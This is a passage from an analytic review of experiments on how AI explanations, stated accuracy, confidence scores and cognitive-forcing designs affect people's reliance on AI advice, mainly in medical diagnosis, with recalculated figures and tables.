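Despite the larger losses, lay people did best overall with written reasons, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. If each display had the same effect on right and wrong predictions at any level of accuracy, the net gains in percentage points would be:

- written reasons: 13.4 × *p* − 21.1 × (1 − *p*)
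- prediction only: 8.6 × *p* − 14.6 × (1 − *p*)

At 83.3% accuracy these come to about 7.7 and 4.7 points, which matches the published results apart from rounding. Written reasons add 4.8 points when the AI is right and cost an extra 6.5 when it is wrong. The two displays are equally good when

4.8 × *p* = 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. Below that, people would do better with the bare prediction.

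Written reasons give lay people a net gain in right answers only when the AI is more than about 61% accurate, and the bare prediction does so only above about 63%. Below 61%, lay people would do better without any AI. On these figures, whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth showing, written reasons give them more right answers than the bare prediction does.

This counts every error equally, which is a poor assumption for skin cancer. Mistaking a nevus for a melanoma leads to an unnecessary appointment, but mistaking a melanoma for a nevus may delay cancer treatment. At 83.3% accuracy, written reasons add 4.0 right answers per 100 photographs through the AI's right predictions and remove 1.1 through its wrong ones. They would do more harm than good if the errors they caused were more than about 3.7 times as harmful as the errors they prevented. Nearly all the benefit of the AI's help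 as a whole came from fewer false alarms, since it raised accuracy by 11 points on nevi and by only 0.5 on melanomas, a gain that could easily be chance.

The 58% is also only a rough guide. The overall advantage of written reasons over the prediction alone was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and a less accurate AI would make different errors. Even lay people might notice some of those errors and start to ignore the AI.

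### Primary care physicians naming skin diseases

The 153 physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, starting with the most likely. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis, and the rest showed one of 30 others. The AI was right about 79% of the time on average.

Working alone, physicians ranked the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. The AI's help raised this by 21.5 points, to about 33%. The prediction without an explanation brought the largest gain (25.8 points), followed by heat maps (21.6), similar photographs (21.0) and written reasons (17.7). This is the reverse of the lay results, but with only about 40 physicians per display, the differences could be due to chance. The true effect of written reasons could plausibly be anywhere from 21 points worse to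 4 points better than that of the prediction alone.

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. In its account of the study, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, therefore describes expertise as a "firewall" against bad advice.

However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose. If they were right alone about as often on these photographs as on the others, abandoning every right answer would have lowered their accuracy by only 11.5 percentage points. Lay people, who were right about 70% of the time, could lose far more. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also show no change in accuracy, despite following bad advice.

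The physicians' larger problem was that they relied on the AI too little. If they had always listed its diagnosis first, their first diagnosis would have been right about 79% of the time instead of 33%. Counting all three diagnoses, they were right about 60% of the time with the AI's help, so they often seem to have listed its answer second or third. Someone reluctant to follow an AI will also resist its errors without recognising them as errors.

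Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks are not directly comparable. They therefore also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and measured the share of each group that was "deferential", meaning right only when the AI was right. That share was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and about 7 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

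This is better evidence that expertise matters, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. A person who doesn't recognise a disease will get it wrong whether or not they listen to the AI. Each person also saw only two or three wrong predictions. Lay people classed as deferential had been less accurate on their own (65.8% versus 72.5%), and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the users who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But here too, some people may have been classed as deferential just because they were bad at judging moles.

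The results on confidence are more favourable to explanations. Physicians became significantly more confident only with heat maps (by 2.8 points) and written reasons (by 3.5). With written reasons, their confidence also correlated more strongly with their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked alone). Some of that improvement might come from seeing the AI's prediction. But when the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with written reasons than with the other displays, whereas lay people's matched it worse. Physicians may therefore have learned something from the reasons about when to doubt themselves, even though they did not make more correct diagnoses.

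### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a clearer benefit for experts. They asked 101 American radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, to diagnose 20 patients each. Every case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4:

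- a standard answer, with little or no explanation
- a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, with a short justification for each
- step-by-step reasons leading to a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasons were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the standard answer (0.3 to 14.2). Compared with working without AI, seeing the standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points and seeing the list raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

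But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasons and in 15 with the standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues published how often radiologists followed the AI, divided by whether its diagnosis and its explanation were right. Combining these percentages gives the following:

| | Standard answer | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|
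| AI right | 75% of cases | 80% of cases |
| Followed right diagnoses | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Followed wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 30.4% |
| Difference (points) | 60.6 | 62.0 |

Radiologists overrode about 70% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasons and 72% when it gave the standard answer, so the reasons did not help them catch more errors. The two groups were also almost equally good at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

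The table also shows where the 7.2 points came from. With step-by-step reasons, radiologists gave a right answer that matched the AI's in 0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9% of all cases, 7.2 points more than the 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7% with the standard answer. If the standard answer had also been right 80% of the time, and radiologists had followed its right diagnoses just as often, the 66.7% would have been 71.1%. So up to 4.4 of the 7.2 points may come from the AI being right in one more case. The true share is probably smaller, because some radiologists got that case right even when the AI's answer was wrong. The rest comes from radiologists following right diagnoses slightly more often.

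Spitzer and colleagues ran two checks of their own, with conflicting results. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasons than with the standard answer. But when they kept only the cases in which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. The percentages imply that only eight cases remained. On these, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons, 89.6% with the standard answer, 95.8% with the list and 77.6% without AI. Eight mostly easy cases are too few to rule out a real benefit, and the whole experiment had only 20 cases, so a single case has a large influence on the main result.

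The radiologists also do not seem to have judged the AI by the quality of its reasons. They followed its correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time, whether or not the step-by-step reasons contained errors.

The list of five diagnoses had a much worse effect. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was right. This is surprising because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, and the list, like Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations, gave people alternatives to the AI's answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it.

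In every group, radiologists were less accurate than the AI alone, as in the early experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

### Sources that seem to support a wrong answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook as explanations. Forty-six physicians who worked in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, they saw the AI's choice and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

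To study reliance, Chanda and colleagues used the two measures that Schemmer and colleagues designed, which cover only the cases where exactly one of the two, physician or AI, was right at first. There were 219 of these:

| | A passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

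Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when the sources seemed not to support it, but they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues say physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but did not establish the answer.

In the same figures, apparent support was still a useful sign. When physicians found a supporting passage, the AI was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%). When they found none, it was right in 50 of 75 (67%). Relying on the sign was therefore reasonable, even though it sometimes led to errors. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 141 of the 219 cases, but would have got 171 right by following the AI every time. Under-reliance caused more of their errors than "false reliance" did, as they rejected 61 right answers and accepted 17 wrong ones.

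It is also uncertain whether the passages caused the difference. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. No group saw answers without sources. The estimate of how often physicians resisted supported wrong answers comes from only 23 decisions, with a confidence interval of 17% to 53%.

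### Heat maps and sleep recordings

Heat maps might help doctors more than lay people, because doctors know which parts of an image matter. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study, asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without a model's help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Seeing a sound model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them.

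Other clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which might, for example, diagnose pneumonia because the patient was old. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which an expert should recognize as a bad basis for a diagnosis, but the difference of about 2 points was not significant.

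In 2024, Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-rays. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the AI when explanations pointed to features of the image in question than when they compared it with typical examples. The effect was largely unconscious, and the radiologists may have been more accurate only because they were more receptive. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that heat maps make radiologists defer more quickly to the AI's diagnoses, whether right or wrong.

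Kraft and colleagues' own experiment gave a more encouraging result. Eight professionals each searched about 12 hours of overnight recordings for arousals, which are brief interruptions of sleep. They worked without AI, with an AI that only marked arousals, or with a transparent version that also showed its confidence and which signals had influenced it. Some had the AI's marks from the start, while others marked arousals themselves first and then used the AI to review their work. When used for review, the transparent version improved the detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% compared with the version that only marked them.

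This study comes closer to ordinary clinical work than most experiments, and seven of the eight participants said they would use the system with few or no changes. But the sample was very small, and the transparent version combined explanations with confidence scores, so either could have caused the improvement. Transparency and the later review also took more time, and most participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

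### What separates the favourable results from the rest?

Spitzer's and Chanda's experiments both found gains of about 12 points when they compared explained advice with no advice. An accurate AI can produce such a gain without any explanation. Xu's physicians, for example, improved most when they saw only the prediction. Comparisons between explained and unexplained predictions found smaller effects or none, except in the small sleep study and in Spitzer's experiment, where the 7.2-point gain partly reflects a more accurate AI.

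Results also look better when researchers measure trust. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations raised dermatologists' trust in an AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses. According to Xu and colleagues, the same experiment found no significant difference in diagnostic performance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026), a systematic review, found positive results in 24 of the 33 studies that measured clinicians' trust and 23 of the 34 that measured effects on decisions. Only six studies measured safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm.

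Unlike in most of the other studies, the experts in the sleep study had already formed their own view, and the explanation pointed to a particular stretch of a recording that they could inspect. Both differences could make explanations more useful. The second is similar to Fok and Weld's condition that an explanation should let the user check the answer. A lay person given a list of reasons why a mole might be a melanoma can look for those features, but finding them is not enough to confirm the diagnosis.

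Xu and colleagues' results somewhat support the idea that experts should judge first. Half of their participants saw the AI's prediction before answering. Among physicians who were given written reasons, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Among lay people it was about 8 points higher on average, which was not significant. But the order made no difference to final accuracy in either group. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians more when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis. Judging first may make doctors less likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong.

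In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe (2026) reports that Xu thinks clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form their opinion. This is plausible and fits the results for medical students, but it implies only that experts are harder to mislead. A 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, summarised by Kraft and colleagues, found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experienced ones did not benefit significantly. An expert who can already judge the case has less to learn from the AI's reasons, so experts can be better at resisting bad explanations and still gain less from good ones.

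## Do accuracy figures, confidence scores and other aids calibrate trust better?

Explanations are an indirect way to show how reliable a system is. Designers can also show users the system's overall accuracy or a confidence score for each prediction, or change when and how users see its advice. All of these have worked in some experiments and failed in others, partly because users also have to judge their own ability at the task.

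### Telling users the system's accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again. Each person judged 40 dates, saw a model's prediction after each answer and could switch to it. Some people saw no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. After 20 dates, everyone learned how often they and the model had been right, which for the model was always 80%. To keep the stated figures truthful, the researchers built a separate model for each one, and all four models made the same predictions for the 40 dates.

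Before the feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. That share fell to about 1.4% once they had seen the model's score.

In a second experiment with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. After a perfect score, people still followed a model with a stated accuracy of 90% more than one with 60%, but after a score of 55% there was no clear difference. In a third experiment, 1,042 people all saw the same predictions in the second half. People followed these predictions more if the model had done well in the first half, whatever its stated accuracy.

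Users have good reason to consider how often they see the model get predictions right, since an accuracy figure from old data may not hold for new cases. But 20 predictions are a small sample. If a model is right 80% of the time, about 9% of users will see it get 13 or fewer of 20 right, and they may wrongly stop relying on it.

People in the first experiment followed the model more after the feedback, even when it had scored 80% against a stated accuracy of 95%. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. Yin and colleagues think people mainly compare the model's score with their own, except when the model's score is far below its stated accuracy. They suggest having people make some of their own predictions before using a model, so that they learn how accurate they are.

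Without that comparison, an accuracy figure may have no effect. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications. People first answered alone, then saw the system's choice and made a final decision. One group saw only the choice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read both the accuracy figure and an analogy, which for instance compared the system's reliability to that of a five-day weather forecast or to the punctuality of French trains.

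The accuracy figure did not significantly change how often people followed the system. Their final decisions were right 54% of the time without the figure and 55% with it, but significantly less often with the analogies (48%). People who knew the subject of their analogy felt they understood the system better, but they did not rely on it more appropriately. Some distrusted the system because they distrusted weather forecasts. In a follow-up study, 248 people each saw every kind of analogy, and again the analogies did not lead to appropriate reliance.

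The system was right about seven of the ten applications, so anyone who copied it would have scored 70%. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right only 43% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the system's, only the system would be right in about 40 of every 100 applications (0.70 × 57), and only the person in about 13 (0.30 × 43). The system would therefore be right in about three quarters of their disagreements, but people switched to its answer in only about 40% of them.

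He and colleagues suspect that people overestimated their own ability, but they did not measure this. They also tested only one accuracy figure, 75%. In the speed-dating experiment, a stated accuracy of 90% had a clear effect but 70% did not, so 75% may be close to what people already assume.

People can also misread the figure. Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of fake hotel reviews, reports that showing any accuracy figure made people trust the system's predictions more, even 50%, which is no better than a coin toss. Rewording the figure as a frequency, such as 5 out of 10, removed almost all of this effect.

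Some researchers have tried to convey a system's reliability without a number. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested a debugging exercise with 234 people trying to spot fake reviews. The exercise did not improve their estimates of the AI's performance or their reliance on it. Disclosing a specific weakness did not consistently improve calibration in Ventura and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment either.

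### What does a confidence score add?

An accuracy figure is the same for every prediction, so users can't use it to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They can use a confidence score for this if it tends to be higher for right predictions. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of predictions with that score that are right. The table shows two invented systems that each score 50 predictions at 90% and another 50 at 60%.

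| Score shown | Calibrated system | Overconfident system |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 of 50 right (90%) | 36 of 50 right (72%) |
| 60% | 30 of 50 right (60%) | 26 of 50 right (52%) |
| All predictions | 75 of 100 right | 62 of 100 right |

The overconfident system's scores still show which predictions are more likely to be right, but a user who takes them literally will rely on the system too much. A calibrated score, though, may not help a user decide which predictions to trust. If a system is right 75% of the time and shows 75% with every prediction, its score is perfectly calibrated but adds nothing to the accuracy figure.

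Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores and explanations on the same task. They showed 72 participants eight facts about an American from the 1994 census, such as age and occupation, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After answering, participants could keep their answer or use the AI's. Some had to choose without seeing the AI's answer. Half saw a confidence score in words, for example that the model was correct 8 times out of 10 on similar people. The researchers had checked that the scores were well calibrated.

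Each participant judged 40 people, eight from each of five confidence bands between 50% and 100%. When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw the score chose its answer significantly more often than those who did not. Below 80% the two groups differed little, and below 60% participants who saw the score seemed to use the AI slightly less. Those without scores relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect when participants could not see the AI's answer, so participants were responding to the score and not just to how sensible the answer looked.

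The scores did not make people's final decisions more accurate, however.

### Why didn't better calibration improve decisions?

Suppose that someone using the calibrated system in the table is right 70% of the time without help, and is equally good at all the cases. They can follow the system on the 50 predictions with a 90% score and get 45 right, then decide the other 50 themselves and get 35 right. That makes 80 right answers, compared with 75 if they always follow the system and 70 if they decide every case themselves.

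But the cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for the person. Suppose the person is right on 85% of the high-confidence cases and 55% of the low-confidence ones, which is still 70% overall. The same strategy then gives 45 + 27.5 = 72.5 right answers, fewer than following the system every time. The person's reliance would match the system's confidence, but their own answers would be no better than the system's when it was unsure.

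Zhang and colleagues found this pattern. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate than they were at every level of its confidence. People already mostly agreed with the AI when it was confident, so it could correct few of their answers, and when it was unsure, their own answers were no better than the AI's. To try to give some participants an advantage, the researchers trained a version of the AI without marital status, the most important fact, and told them so. But this version was almost as accurate as the full one (83% versus 84% in ordinary testing), so the extra fact gave participants little advantage.

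In a second experiment, nine people saw SHAP feature weights instead of a confidence score. Like people with neither aid, they switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. In principle, they could have worked out the AI's confidence by adding up the bars for and against a high income, since a total near zero means the AI is unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect people only checked whether the main reasons were sensible. Being married, for example, was a sensible reason for predicting a high income, but it appeared with both confident and unconfident predictions.

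The experiment had only nine participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect of explanations. But participants used the score significantly more than the explanation, as one would expect if people need a signal they don't have to calculate.

Scores don't always make people cautious. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals. People trusted a system's wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right alone, and even when they were shown that the system was not confident. All four kinds of information about the system that the researchers tested made people trust its recommendations more.

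*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's confidence in individual predictions significantly changed people's beliefs about its overall accuracy. But the model's stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether people followed its predictions.

### Scores and explanations together

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments in which 242 people judged loan or job applications. Everyone saw the AI's confidence. Some also saw an explanation of the individual prediction, such as feature weights, and others saw more general rules or a summary of how the model behaved.

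The study's statistical model implies that, when the AI was correct, people given rules or a summary were right 49% of the time if the AI's confidence was low and 73% if it was high. People given explanations of the particular prediction were right 59% and 81% of the time. Confidence therefore seems to have mattered more than the kind of explanation. But the high-confidence predictions were about different applications, which may also have been easier for people to judge, and every group in the analysis saw confidence scores. The figures also cover only correct predictions, so a display that made people accept every prediction would have scored well.

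When the AI was wrong and unsure, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition (how much someone enjoys thinking hard) and increased it among people with a high one. This finding is based on only 133 decisions, so it is at best a reason to test the idea again.

A display like this depends on calibrated scores. Developers can adjust a model's scores by checking them against cases with known answers, though the adjustment may not hold for new kinds of case. The language models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had imperfectly calibrated internal confidence, but those models are several generations old, so current ones may differ.

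### Making people think before they accept

People can ignore a score as easily as an explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, therefore tested cognitive forcing, which changes the procedure so that people have to think about a decision. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

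In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence score. In the forcing designs, they had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well they identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
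| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 points, but when the AI suggestion was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also barely changed their accuracy over all the meals. The published averages imply that people accepted about 72% of right suggestions with the ordinary designs and 67% with forcing. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong suggestions therefore grew from about 8 points to 19, but rejecting more right suggestions cancelled most of the benefit.

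Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a team that picks the most popular design might increase over-reliance.

Every version with AI included explanations, so the experiment can't show whether people used the explanations better or would have improved just as much with the suggestion alone. Buçinca and colleagues also found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so it is unclear how much choosing before seeing the AI's suggestion contributed.

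Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested that design separately. They gave 300 people the student-records task from their 2025 experiment and randomly assigned them to see the AI's prediction either from the start or only after answering themselves. Half of each group also saw explanations. Answering first increased over-reliance, multiplying the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 1.6. People who answered first also took longer to finish the study, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8.

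The results may differ partly because the AI's mistakes were easier to spot in the meal experiment, where anyone who looked carefully at the photograph could see the bread or rice it had missed. A student's record doesn't show as clearly whether the student will drop out, so people may still be unsure after thinking about it and be glad of advice. Neither team tested this explanation. Spillner and colleagues also paid no bonus for accuracy, although they point out that careless participants would have been more likely to keep their first answer than to switch.

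The order also changed the effect of explanations on trust ratings. When people chose first, those who saw explanations gave higher ratings than those who did not (3.34 versus 3.20 out of 5). When people saw the prediction right away, those who saw explanations gave lower ratings (3.09 versus 3.25). So a finding about explanations from one procedure may not hold in another.

### Changing the explanation to suit the user's trust

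The same explanation may help a user who trusts the system too little and mislead one who trusts it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, studied doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms and lay people answering school science questions. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision and learned which answer was right. Then they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

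When doctors and the AI initially disagreed, the doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. In these cases, they also rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The researchers did not manipulate how much doctors trusted the AI, so trust may not have caused all of these differences. Doctors who are sceptical of AI in general, for example, would both report low trust and reject more advice.

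In the next experiments, people whose trust was 4 or lower saw a few sentences supporting the AI's answer. This reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and improved final accuracy by 10% to 19%. In a separate test, people whose trust was above 8 saw reasons why the answer might be wrong, like the critical half of a two-sided explanation. This reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%.

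Supporting reasons could have reduced under-reliance just by making people accept everything. To check for this, Srinivasan and Thomason added the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance together. If people accept a share *r* of right predictions and a share *w* of wrong ones,

over-reliance + under-reliance = *w* + (1 − *r*) = 1 − (*r* − *w*)

Since *r* − *w* is discrimination, the sum falls only when people get better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. It fell by 9% to 38% with supporting reasons and by 19% to 36% with reasons against.

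Showing the reasons every time helped less, and always showing supporting reasons made doctors' decisions less accurate. The researchers suggest that people who always see explanations see many misleading ones and lose trust in them.

Part of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. People who saw supporting reasons had to wait 15 seconds before their final decision, and in another test a ten-second pause alone reduced over-reliance when trust was high. But when trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking had no clear benefit, so waiting alone is unlikely to explain why supporting reasons worked.

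The method would be hard to use in practice. The system needs a measure of how much the user trusts it, and few people would rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour, but none of their methods could reliably identify moments of low or high trust. Participants also learned the right answer each time, whereas a doctor may not find out for weeks, or ever, whether a diagnosis was correct.

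### What if the number is missing, out of date or wrong?

Users often have no accuracy figure or confidence score for a particular question. They can still check the answer against a source or look for contradictions in the explanation.

An explanation can also show why an accuracy figure may not apply to new cases, as when one showed that Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier relied on the word "Posting". Yin and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of describing a model's training and test data, so that users can judge whether the figure applies to their own cases.

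If an AI's confidence scores are too high, explanations can give users a separate reason to doubt or trust its answers. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, supporting reasons helped most when the AI was overconfident. This AI was right only 64% of the time, slightly less often than lay people working alone (67%), so some of the distrust was deserved. People still made better decisions with the reasons, perhaps because they could judge an argument about school science for themselves.

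An explanation can't fully correct a bad score, though. For example, the overconfident system in the table is right on 72% of the predictions it scores at 90%. Suppose, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, that an implausible explanation divides the odds that a prediction is right by 4 and a plausible one multiplies them by 1.5. A user who believes the score and sees an implausible explanation goes from odds of 9 to 1 down to 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance, but the true chance is 39%. With a plausible explanation, the same user goes up to 93%, but the true chance is 79%. To get these estimates right, the user would have to know how often the system's earlier predictions with a 90% score were right.
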